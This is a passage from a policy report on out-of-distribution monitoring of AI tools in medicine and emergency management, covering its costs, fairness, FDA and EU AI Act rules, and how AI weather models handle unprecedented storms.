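The most familiar worry is that staff will learn to ignore alerts. If unfamiliar cases are rare, even a modest false alarm rate can produce far more needless warnings than useful ones. The cost would also fall unevenly. Coleman warns that expensive remedies could leave medical AI to rich health systems, while rural hospitals either go without or use it with little expertise of their own. The same could happen to a county emergency office that has no technical staff. However, Coleman is criticizing outside certification, and he expects DSA to cost little because one vendor could sell the same software to many hospitals. If he is right, a law requiring DSA would not cost much either, so the objection about cost applies mainly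 to checks that someone must build separately for each product or site.

A mandate can also produce checks that satisfy the law but do little else. Detectors easily spot an image of the wrong organ, so a maker facing a vague rule could install one that catches little more and claim to comply. The people who receive warnings can also acknowledge them without taking them seriously. In the US, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided that five written warnings accompanied each report. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) doubt that the warnings made judges more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate such tools and tend to anchor on a score once they have seen it.

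Sargeant and colleagues see a similar risk in Britain. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, people have certain rights over decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", including the right to contest them. An organisation that shows its staff a flag when the model is uncertain can say that a person was involved, and may escape the duties that come with those rights even if that person approves everything. An organisation could use a required OOD warning in the same way, although the warning would respond to unfamiliar inputs rather than to the model's uncertainty.

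False reassurance is the most serious of these harms, because it can occur even with a perfect detector. Suppose a tool reads 1,000 familiar X-rays with an error rate of 5% and 20 unfamiliar ones with an error rate of 50%. It makes 60 errors, 50 of them on familiar X-rays. If the reviewing doctors catch half of all errors, 30 get through. Now add a detector that flags all 20 unfamiliar X-rays and nothing else, and assume that the doctors catch every error on those. If they still catch half of the 50 unflagged errors, 25 get through and the detector has helped. But if they start to assume that unflagged X-rays are safe and catch fewer than 40% of those errors, more than 30 get through, and patients are worse off than they were without the detector.

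The numbers are invented, but the structure is realistic. The doctor learns very little from a missing flag, which lowers the chance of an error only from 5.9% to 5%. Guérin and colleagues warn that very good results at OOD detection can give a false impression of safety, and a legal requirement could strengthen that impression by adding a regulator's approval. Sargeant and colleagues make a related point about systems that withhold uncertain answers. The remaining answers carry no warning, so people may accept them without checking.

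A requirement could also delay access to useful tools. Coleman and Pencina list later access to life-saving devices among the harms of bad regulation, along with compliance spending on devices that endanger nobody. How much delay a monitoring rule would cause depends on whether makers can add a check to a finished product, as some developers claim, or must redesign and retest it. The argument is strongest for tools that already outperform the care patients would otherwise get, because patients' health suffers each month they go without them.

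### Who gets flagged

OOD monitors flag rare cases, and some people are rare in the data because medicine has neglected them. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a basic conflict between fairness, which means treating minorities and majorities equally, and detectors, which are meant to give rare cases higher scores. *FairOD* (2020) notes that ordinary detectors can flag people merely for belonging to a statistical minority, and proposes one designed to flag groups at similar rates.

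In medicine, flagging all patient groups at equal rates may be the wrong target. If a tool fails more often on one group, equal flagging would leave more of that group's errors without a warning. The objection to unequal flagging has to be that the monitor takes a useful tool away from people who would have benefited, or slows their care.

Of the 16,530 samples used to train the model behind Google's skin app DermAssist, 46 came from people with the darkest of six skin types, as did one of the 4,146 used to validate it. (Google says it gathered more data before the launch.) A sensitive monitor built on that data might flag almost every user with that skin type. In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) use the case to ask whether a developer whose tool works well only for some groups should delay it for everyone, release it to everyone, or release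 it only to those groups.

Vandersluis and Savulescu defend the last option with an easier case. Researchers at Cambridge built a tool that predicts the course of breast cancer from the records of almost a million women, and did not offer it to men, who account for about one case in a hundred. Men were no worse off, whereas predictions based on women's data might have harmed them. Holding the tool back would have denied many women a benefit for the sake of equality. Vandersluis and Savulescu extend this argument to melanoma, which is about 30 times as common in light-skinned patients. They are more hesitant here, because past injustice may partly explain why data on darker-skinned patients is missing. They give extra weight to the worse-off group, but accept that a large enough benefit to others can outweigh it.

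Vandersluis and Savulescu approve of this only if developers tell the excluded patients why they are excluded and quickly collect the missing data, and health services make it easier for these patients to see a human specialist. They say regulators must enforce these conditions, since otherwise companies could build for the majority and merely promise to include everyone else later. Vandersluis and Savulescu would offer the app to dark-skinned users too, with accuracy figures for their group, if it sends more of them to specialists and they benefit overall despite the false alarms.

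This is a good reply to the charge that flagging is unfair in itself, because patients lose nothing when they are denied a harmful tool. The reply is weaker when the monitor flags a patient by mistake. Vandersluis and Savulescu acknowledge that OOD detectors could identify which patients to exclude when the groups are too subtle for a simple rule, but they cite doubts about the detectors' reliability in high-stakes uses. Where no workable method of exclusion exists, they would delay the tool for everyone. Anyone who accepts their argument and distrusts detectors is therefore committed to a stricter rule than a monitoring requirement.

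Coleman replies that checking individual images can be fairer than excluding patients by group. A patient from an underrepresented group whose scan the software classifies as ordinary would keep the benefit of the device.

Withholding answers can also fail the patients who most need protection. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied models that abstain when their confidence is low. Across five datasets, abstention raised average accuracy but tended to help the groups on which the models already did well. On one dataset of sentence pairs, answering only the half of cases where the model was most confident raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst.

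The explanation lies in how confident the model is when it is wrong. Jones and colleagues give each case a margin, which equals the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. With a threshold τ, the model abstains on every case whose margin lies between −τ and τ. If F(m) is the share of a group's cases with a margin of at most m, the accuracy on the answers that remain is

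A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

The numerator counts confident right answers, and the denominator counts all confident answers. For a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the bell curve, Jones and colleagues prove that raising the confidence threshold τ improves accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and lowers it for a group that starts below. In the lower group, the model's most confident answers are mostly errors, so abstention removes a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

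Jones and colleagues give the medical example of fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, some of whom may not have been diagnosed yet. Letting the model abstain did not reliably help these patients. An OOD monitor might not help either, because a chest film without a tube looks ordinary. When the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate across groups from the start, abstention improved results for every group, but this training required group labels in the data.

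Abstention need not be so uneven. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a study on predicting school students' answers to questions, reports abstention rates of 19–22% across genders, though rates rose from 15–18% in the younger years to 22–29% in the older ones. However, equal abstention rates do not guarantee equal accuracy, and there is little evidence from medicine. According to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), existing benchmarks do not test fairness, referral to humans and workload together.

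The law may push hospitals to show answers with a warning rather than withhold them. Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues, who apply the Act to credit and reoffending scores, argue that withholding answers is harder to justify than showing them with a warning, because it sends some people through a separate and less consistent process. But a warning can give a prejudiced official an excuse to override a favourable prediction.

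### The factual questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement would shrink if both sides had answers to these questions:

1. Do detectors flag the cases that a model gets wrong, or mostly unusual cases that it gets right? If the latter, Guérin and colleagues are right that a law should target errors.
2. What share of the harm from AI errors comes from unfamiliar inputs? If most of it comes from familiar ones, better testing and outcome tracking deserve the money first.
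3. At a threshold that catches a useful share of unfamiliar cases, how many needless alerts would staff see, and could a small hospital or emergency office afford to handle them?
4. Do people make better decisions when they see a flag, and do they check less carefully when they don't? A detector can be accurate and still do harm if the second effect is larger.
5. Would makers add a check without a law, including those whose products would set off the most alerts? If so, a mandate adds cost and little safety.
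6. How much would a requirement delay useful tools, and how good is the care that patients receive in the meantime?
7. Which patients would the monitor flag most often, and would they do better with the tool's answer or with the care they get in its place?

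## What medical regulators and clinical guidance require today

The FDA has no general rule that makes AI medical devices check whether each input resembles their training data. Its rules for a few types of heart monitor require quality control of the incoming signal, and its rules for several other devices require testing and label warnings. Most of what it has written about monitoring AI in use concerns drift, and that material is only advisory.

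### Where a binding duty could come from

The FDA can regulate software only if it counts as a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that a maker's duties then depend on the device's risk. Makers of all devices must meet general controls, such as reporting adverse events and running a quality management system. Makers of high-risk (class III) devices must also get premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Most AI devices are moderate-risk (class II) and reach the market through the 510(k) pathway.

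A class II device may also have to meet special controls, which are binding requirements for one type of device. The FDA usually writes them when it classifies the first product of a new type through the De Novo process, and later products of that type must meet them too. The agency could therefore require OOD monitoring for one type of device, such as software that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, without requiring it for others. For a class III device, it could make monitoring a condition of approval.

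### The draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what the agency wants from makers of AI devices. This guidance is not binding. It uses "should" for recommendations, and a maker may take another approach that satisfies the law.

The FDA has also been slow to finalize the guidance. It published the draft in January 2025 and put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal year 2026 (FDA, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*). The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency moved it to its top-priority list for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

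In the draft's section on monitoring, the FDA asks makers to look for changes in a device's performance after sale and for their likely causes, such as a different mix of patients, a shift in the input data, missing or duplicated records, or new habits among users. This is mostly drift monitoring. A maker that relies on monitoring to control a risk should describe its plan when it applies to sell the device. Otherwise, the FDA generally requires a plan for 510(k) clearance only if a special control for that type of device requires one. The agency may create such a control for a new type of device, or make a plan a condition of premarket approval.

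The FDA's reasons for monitoring are similar to those for OOD checks. It accepts that makers may not be able to control every risk by testing before release, because a device's environment can change. It also warns that users may miss a decline in performance, for instance when a process is highly automated or when a device predicts an outcome that a different doctor will see later. Both points apply equally to one unusual patient on the first day of use, but the monitoring section covers only change over time.

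The section on testing comes closer to addressing unfamiliar inputs. Where the risk justifies it, makers should test how the model performs under reasonably foreseeable changes in its inputs and conditions of use. They should also plan to analyse results by patients' age, sex, race and ethnicity, by clinical site, and by equipment, such as the brand of camera. Such testing could reveal before release that the chest X-ray tool does badly on children, if the makers thought to include them, but it would not warn a doctor who later runs the tool on a particular child's X-ray.

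The draft does suggest checking individual inputs, in its discussion of cybersecurity. An attacker can alter an input so that a model misreads it, and the FDA suggests that makers consider "strict input verification checks" to make sure data fits expected patterns. These checks might also catch some unusual inputs that nobody has tampered with. But they are meant to catch tampering, and an attacker will try to make the altered image look ordinary, so a maker could follow the advice with a tool that does little to detect patients unfamiliar to the model.

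The draft also cites the principles of good machine learning practice, which the FDA wrote with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021. Under the seventh, makers should consider how well the person and the AI perform together when a person is involved in the decision. For software that helps doctors read images, the FDA says makers typically run a reader study, comparing doctors' performance with and without the tool. If makers followed this advice for an OOD warning, they would have to find out whether doctors read flagged films better because of the flag, which a high detection rate alone would not show.

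Some duties that the draft mentions are binding. Makers must have a programme for managing risk and must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. A maker that identifies unfamiliar inputs as a risk must address it, but a line on the label may be enough. The reporting duty does little about errors that nobody notices.

### Devices whose inputs already need quality control

The FDA already has binding rules on input quality for certain devices. These rules differ widely in whether they require any action when the device is used on a patient.

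Software that screens retinal photographs for disease seems an obvious candidate for a compulsory check, because a blurred photograph can hide the signs. The special controls for this software appear in *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. They cover products such as IDx-DR (FDA, *K203629*, 2021) and EyeArt (FDA, *K200667*, 2020).

The maker must provide a training programme on taking good photographs and test whether the training improves users' performance. It must also measure how results vary with the user and the camera. The label must explain what spoils an image and warn against using the software to look for other diseases. These controls don't require the software to reject a bad photograph, or a sharp photograph of an eye unlike those in the training data. A product may do so anyway, but the rule relies on the trained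 operator to take good photographs.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electrocardiograph software for over-the-counter use* sets the special controls for software that analyses heart rhythms consumers record themselves, without a trained operator. Clinical testing must show that, under the expected conditions of use, the product can obtain a recording good enough to analyse. The maker must also show that people can use the product correctly from the label alone, interpret its output, and understand when to seek medical care. The label must describe situations in which the software may perform worse than expected. These controls cover the product's design, testing and labelling, and do not explicitly require each recording to pass a check. However, a maker would probably find it hard to pass the quality test without some way to discard unusable recordings.

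Two rules for heart monitors come closer to requiring out-of-distribution monitoring. For software that indicates a patient's current cardiovascular status, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the maker to specify acceptable quality control measures for incoming sensor data. For software that predicts cardiovascular events, the maker must describe its quality control measures for sensor data, according to Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2210*, a copy of that rule. These measures presumably operate on live patient data, so they could stop a bad signal before anyone acts on the result.

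Both FDA rules still concern only input quality. A maker could satisfy them with a test that detects a loose sensor or a noisy signal. If a patient has a rare heart condition that was absent from the training data, the sensor may fit and the signal may be clean, so the software will still make a prediction. But the rules do set a useful precedent. The FDA has required makers to account for the quality of incoming data without prescribing a method or an error rate, and it could do the same for OOD monitoring. It would then have to judge whether each maker's method was good enough, which is harder for unfamiliar patients than for loose sensors.

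An August 2025 rule in the eCFR covers an imaging device that measures iron in the liver. It requires the device's label to include instructions for acceptance testing of images before processing. This special control requires the maker only to write the instructions, so the check depends on hospital staff following them.

### A new rule from 2026

In June 2026, FDA (2026) set special controls for software that uses machine learning to take measurements from radiological images and that the maker can update under a plan agreed in advance. This rule is a better guide to the agency's current thinking than the older ones because the agency had several more years of experience with AI devices when it wrote the rule.

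eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* requires test data to be independent of the training data. The test data must include enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other illnesses or images taken with different settings, to estimate how well the software performs on each. Makers must also describe the training data in detail in their design documents.

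The label must describe the patients on whom the maker validated the software, the compatible scanners and imaging protocols, and the results for relevant subgroups. Where applicable, it must also describe situations in which the software may fail, such as when image quality is poor or when the patient belongs to certain subpopulations.

The new label would disclose some of the information that Windecker and colleagues found missing from the public records of older devices. A doctor can learn from it, for example, that the maker validated the software only on adults. If a technician runs the software on a child's scan anyway, the special controls don't require it to warn the technician or reject the scan.

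The FDA has recently considered the risk that a device fails on certain patients and chosen testing and disclosure as the remedy. This is some evidence that regulators have not simply overlooked the problem. It is weaker evidence that they considered OOD monitoring and rejected it, because special controls address the risks of one type of device and the rule does not discuss alternatives. Disclosure also does not address differences that doctors cannot see.

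### Software outside the device rules

A monitoring requirement written into the device rules would not cover some of the software that doctors use. Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including electronic patient records and some clinical decision support. According to the Congressional Research Service, clinical decision support software must, among other things, let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations to qualify for the exclusion.

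The FDA updated its guidance on decision support on January 6, 2026. Like the agency's other guidance, it is not legally enforceable, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*. According to another law firm's summary, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA may choose not to apply the device rules ("enforcement discretion") to some software that produces a diagnostic recommendation if a healthcare provider is in the loop. This does not extend to software that analyses the image itself, so the chest X-ray tool would remain a regulated device.

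The exclusion is based on the assumption that a doctor who can see the basis for a recommendation can catch its errors. That is reasonable when the error is a misapplied guideline or a wrong laboratory value, but less convincing when the patient is OOD. Suppose a patient in intensive care has just had heart surgery, and software recommends sending the patient home, listing normal blood pressure and oxygen readings as its reasons. The doctor can confirm every reading and still not know that the model's training data included no such patients.

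The FDA is generally moving towards fewer requirements before sale. The Congressional Research Service describes its recent approach as somewhat deregulatory in certain cases, and notes that an exemption from 510(k) notification had been under consideration for several types of AI radiology device. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI sets no expectations, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

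### Surveillance and research

The US government has been more active on overseeing devices after they are sold. Congress ordered the FDA to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform in hospitals. In September 2025, the FDA also asked the public how best to measure performance in real use.

In December 2026 the patient-safety organisation ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to build a surveillance system for AI devices. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data on the devices they use, and post the results on public dashboards. It will also test selected devices itself. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, so these tests can presumably cover only a small share.

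The dashboards could show that a device does worse at some hospitals than at others, and perhaps worse on some groups of patients if the data is detailed enough. They could not warn a doctor about the patient being treated. They could still inform the dispute over OOD monitoring by helping to show how much harm comes from unfamiliar cases, which hardly anyone knows at present. When ECRI (2026) surveyed 124 people, mostly hospital safety, quality and compliance leaders, 31% had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small, and the errors could have had any cause, but the large share who were unsure suggests that hospitals often lack the means to tell whether an output is wrong.

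The FDA does study individual OOD inputs in its own laboratories. In its programme *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency warns that data a model did not encounter during development can lead to unexpected outputs. It lists a project on detecting OOD inputs separately from one on monitoring drift, so its scientists recognise the difference between the two. *First, Do No Harm*, written by FDA staff, makes the same distinction. The programme is research and places no duty on makers.

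In November 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). The second decision also matters for OOD monitoring, because a monitor that repeatedly flags a tool's inputs achieves little if nobody at the hospital has the authority to stop using the tool.

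### The European Union's AI Act

The EU instead covers high-risk AI in many fields with one law, the AI Act of 2024. A medical device that uses AI counts as high-risk under the Act if an outside body must assess it before sale. The Act does not mention OOD monitoring, but several of its duties concern the same problem.

Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the hospital, as far as it controls the input data, to make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Article 72 requires makers to monitor their systems after sale, which is closer to drift monitoring.

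A regulator could read Article 14 as calling for a warning on unfamiliar inputs, since a doctor can hardly detect an anomaly that has no visible signs. A manufacturer could argue that clear instructions and a trained user are enough, and the wording allows either reading.

Device makers do not have to meet these duties yet, because the Act as adopted applies them to medical devices only from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, and in December it proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly.

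| Text | Force | What it demands | Reaches the single input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices (2025) | Advice to makers, still a draft in October 2026 | Testing by subgroup, robustness tests, plans to monitor performance | Only as a suggested defence against cyber attack |
| FDA rule on retinal screening software | Binds makers | Operator training, testing across users and cameras, warnings about image quality | No |
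| FDA rule on consumer heart-rhythm software | Binds makers | Proof that the product can obtain usable recordings, label describing weak spots | Not explicitly |
| FDA rules on cardiovascular indicators | Bind makers | Quality control measures for sensor data | Yes, for quality but not unfamiliarity |
| FDA rule on liver-iron imaging (2025) | Binds makers | Instructions for acceptance testing of images | Yes, for quality, if staff follow the label |
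| FDA rule on radiology measurement software (2026) | Binds makers | Testing by subgroup, label describing validated patients and likely failures | No |
| FDA guidance on decision support (2026) | Advice | Explains which software the FDA will leave alone | No |
| FDA contract with ECRI (2026) | Binds ECRI, not makers or hospitals in general | Public data on how devices perform in hospitals | No |
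| EU AI Act (2024) | Law for makers and hospitals, not yet applicable to medical devices | Resilience, human oversight, suitable input data, monitoring after sale | Possibly, depending on how regulators read Article 14 |

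## Emergency management and public safety: systems, failures and rules

Most patients that a hospital's AI tool assesses resemble those in its training data. Emergency managers, however, care most about storms, floods and fires that exceed anything on record, and the training data contains few or no such events. A monitor that withheld the output for every OOD input could withhold a hurricane forecast when people most need it. An OOD warning is therefore useful only if the people who receive it have something else to rely on.

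They also have very different amounts of time. Forecasters can follow a hurricane for days and compare several models. A person answering emergency calls may have seconds to decide whether a caller is describing a cardiac arrest.

### A weather model that never saw a strong cyclone

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a controlled test of the problem by deleting strong cyclones from a model's training data. The deleted cyclones stood in for gray swans, which are extreme events that are physically possible but absent from the historical record.

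The model, FourCastNet, predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to forecast the next six hours. Sun and colleagues trained it on five versions of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The first version kept everything from 1979 to 2015. The second left out every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed nearly all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the top three of five. This cut the data by a quarter, so the third version, a control, dropped a quarter of the samples at random but kept the strong cyclones. The last two versions each left out the strong cyclones of a single ocean basin, the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. The researchers trained five copies of the model on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones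 from 2018 to 2023.

Cyclones are stronger when the pressure at their centre is lower, and Category 5 corresponds to less than 970 hPa in this data. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the full and control models went below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the model trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first, and none went below 980 hPa in five days. An emergency manager relying on that model would have prepared for a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5. The results for all 20 cyclones were similar. A few of that model's forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

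Nothing in the output showed that the forecast was wrong, and ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. The model trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, weak cyclones, and the paths of strong ones. In a real cyclone, wind and pressure balance each other in a known way. Both this model and the full model broke that rule to about the same degree near the centre, so a monitor that checked for the balance would have flagged good forecasts along with bad ones.

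Whether an OOD monitor would have helped depends on when the forecast began. Some forecasts began a day after the cyclone had passed the 988 hPa mark, so the starting conditions were already unlike anything in the tropical training data. A monitor could have caught those if it checked the tropics separately. A check on pressure worldwide would have missed them, because the training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure. Other forecasts began a day before the cyclone reached the mark, when the atmosphere still resembled the training data. The model had some skill for about a day, then stalled as the storm approached the limit of its tropical training data. A check on the initial input would probably have passed these forecasts, although they gave the most notice.

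Sun and colleagues call for research into early signs that an AI weather model is failing. They tested only one model and one kind of event, but they expect other models that learn in the same way to have the same weakness. They also removed strong cyclones from the training data, which a forecasting agency would not normally do, so in practice the result applies to a storm stronger than any similar one on record.

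### Unprecedented in one place, familiar in another

The models trained without one basin's strong cyclones did much better. They predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many Category 5 storms in that basin, presumably because they had learned from similar storms in other oceans.

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai, with about $3 billion in estimated insurance losses and five reported deaths. In a follow-up study by the same group, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) examined forecasts of the storm from three AI models. Averaged over a box 100 km across, the peak 12-hour rainfall was 60 mm, compared with a maximum of 33 mm in the training data for that area. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm. FuXi got the timing and location right but predicted less than 33 mm.

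According to Sun and colleagues, a model could forecast such an event by extrapolating from weaker storms in the same place, or by what they call translocation, which is learning from storms elsewhere that were at least as strong and worked in the same way. They found evidence of translocation but not of extrapolation. The evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment because they lacked the resources to retrain these larger models from scratch. They relied instead on partial retraining and on measuring which regions of the map influence a model's prediction for Dubai.

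Researchers call the Dubai storm a regional gray swan because the training data included comparable storms in other parts of the world. A global gray swan would be stronger than any similar event anywhere. If Dubai's emergency office had used a monitor that compared predicted rainfall with the local record, the monitor would have flagged the forecasts from GraphCast and AIFS, which were nearly right. It would not have flagged FuXi's, which was far too low but within the familiar range. A better monitor would also have to compare the forecast with similar storms elsewhere, and deciding which storms count as similar takes a good deal of meteorology.

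### Whether AI models do worse on records

Several studies from 2026 appear to disagree about how well current models forecast record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the size of the record. Co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded in a statement from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

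Several groups have since disputed the comparison, because the AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested each give a single forecast. Developers usually train such a model to minimise its squared error, so it learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 42°C and a 70% chance of reaching 38°C. The best forecast by squared error is the average, 39.2°C, which is below the record. If researchers look only at days when the record fell, this forecast is 2.8°C too low every time. HRES simulates one possible future instead of an average, so it sometimes forecasts 42°C.

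A fairer test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one on heat over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39–45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for the two AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16%, but the AI ensembles still gave better probabilities for extreme heat.

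*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on weather from 2022 and found that they beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every lead time. For wind, the advantage shrank as the records became more extreme and the forecasts longer. The study also found that rankings of single-forecast models can reverse when researchers switch to a different estimate of the actual weather.

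The choice of score also affects which model looks better. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), HRES predicts records much more often than the AI models do. It tends to score better when researchers count only the days on which an extreme event occurred, while AI models tend to score better when false alarms are penalized more heavily than misses. Many emergency managers would rather evacuate needlessly than be caught unprepared. They don't necessarily need HRES for this, because an ensemble lets them set their own balance between false alarms and misses, for example by acting whenever a tenth of its members predict a record.

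The newer results weaken the claim that AI forecasts generally fail on unprecedented weather. They don't overturn the cyclone experiment, because they count local records as unprecedented, and a record temperature in one town may be ordinary in a similar town elsewhere. Nobody has shown that current models can forecast an extreme event that would be unprecedented anywhere in the world.

### Physics-based forecasts as the fallback

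Weather agencies have an unusually good fallback if an AI model fails, because they still run physics-based models every day. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have begun to use. Its developers trained it on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 real cyclones. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its five-day position forecasts were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. It also predicted wind speeds better than a specialised US hurricane model.

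Forecasters average several models into a consensus rather than rely on any one. When Alet and colleagues added their model to the consensus, position forecasts improved by 28% on average and intensity forecasts by 6%. At long lead times, the existing consensus predicted intensity better than the new model alone, so the physics-based models still contribute something.

The AI model's errors correlate only weakly with those of the physics-based models, so forecasters can check its forecast for each storm against theirs. If the AI model predicts a Category 3 hurricane and the physics-based models predict a Category 5, a forecaster has reason to doubt the AI model without any OOD detector. The check is imperfect because the AI model starts from ECMWF's analysis of the current weather, and any errors in that analysis will affect its forecast. The check also depends on continued funding to run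 the physics-based models.

Forecasters can also compare models to learn which part of a prediction to doubt. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested other AI ensembles on tropical cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025, one of these ensembles gave better probabilities for the storm's location than ECMWF's ensemble did. Yet it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. Forecasters can therefore trust the AI model more for a storm's location than for its peak winds. A single warning that the input is unfamiliar would not show which of the two predictions to doubt.

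Developers train many weather models on ERA5, which is not available in real time, so live forecasts have to start from a different estimate of the weather. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) warns that even modest differences between the two can make forecasts worse, and that the mismatch can grow as a fixed model ages. A very sensitive OOD monitor might therefore also flag every daily forecast, in calm weather as well as in storms.

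### Floods, fires, damage maps and emergency calls

Flood forecasts share the weather model's problem because they start from predicted rain. They also have a second problem, which is that a river may behave differently at levels nobody has measured. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports an encouraging result on rainfall from StormGen, an AI model that generates artificial storms. Its developers removed the 96 most extreme storm periods from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, and the model still produced storms as long and intense as many of those removed. But the developers gave it each storm's initial rainfall and told it to generate an extreme storm. Such storms could help a city plan its flood defences, but the test does not show that a forecaster would have predicted Harvey. During a flood,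 forecasters can fall back on upstream river gauges and on hydrological models that calculate how water runs off the land.

Wildfire systems include cameras that detect smoke and models that predict how a fire will spread. Low cloud at sunrise might cause errors in smoke detection, and a model trained on forests might mispredict a fire that jumps from house to house. The older fallbacks are lookouts, aircraft, calls from the public, and the spread models that fire agencies used before. An operator can rule out a false smoke alarm by looking at the camera image, so a warning on an odd image does little harm. If a warning casts doubt on a spread forecast, a fire crew in the path of the flames can't wait for someone to check it and would have to assume the worst.

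OOD monitoring suits damage mapping better. In damage mapping, a model compares satellite images from before and after a disaster and grades the damage to each building. A model trained on hurricanes and earthquakes, which tear off roofs and bring down walls, may miss mudslide damage because a house full of mud can look intact from above. Rescuers may then go elsewhere. But the agency usually has hours rather than seconds to check the results, so a monitor could flag the most doubtful parts of the map for analysts to check first, either by examining the images or by sending a team.

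*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler, 2025) describes a method that estimates how likely the input and the model's prediction are together, rather than judging the input alone. On several kinds of scientific data, including satellite images, low likelihood was associated with large prediction errors. This partly answers the objection that OOD detectors flag unusual cases rather than wrong predictions. The general problem is similar to damage mapping, but an agency would still have to test the method on a type of disaster missing from the training data.

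AI in emergency call handling is harder to monitor. Software can transcribe and translate calls, or detect signs of a cardiac arrest, as in a Danish system tested in a randomised trial with dispatchers. Unfamiliar input might be a rare dialect, a whispering child or a very bad line. Call-takers can still ask the scripted questions that emergency services used before the software was introduced, even while it runs. The danger is that if the software misses a cardiac arrest because it can't process the caller's speech, the call-taker sees the same blank screen as when nothing is wrong. A warning that the software can't process the call would help if it arrived within seconds.

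A large disaster would severely test an out-of-distribution monitor for emergency calls. After an earthquake, hundreds of people may call at once about collapsed buildings and gas leaks, with sirens in the background. The monitor would flag many of those calls as unfamiliar, and staff would have the least time to read the warnings.

### The snack bag at Kenwood High School

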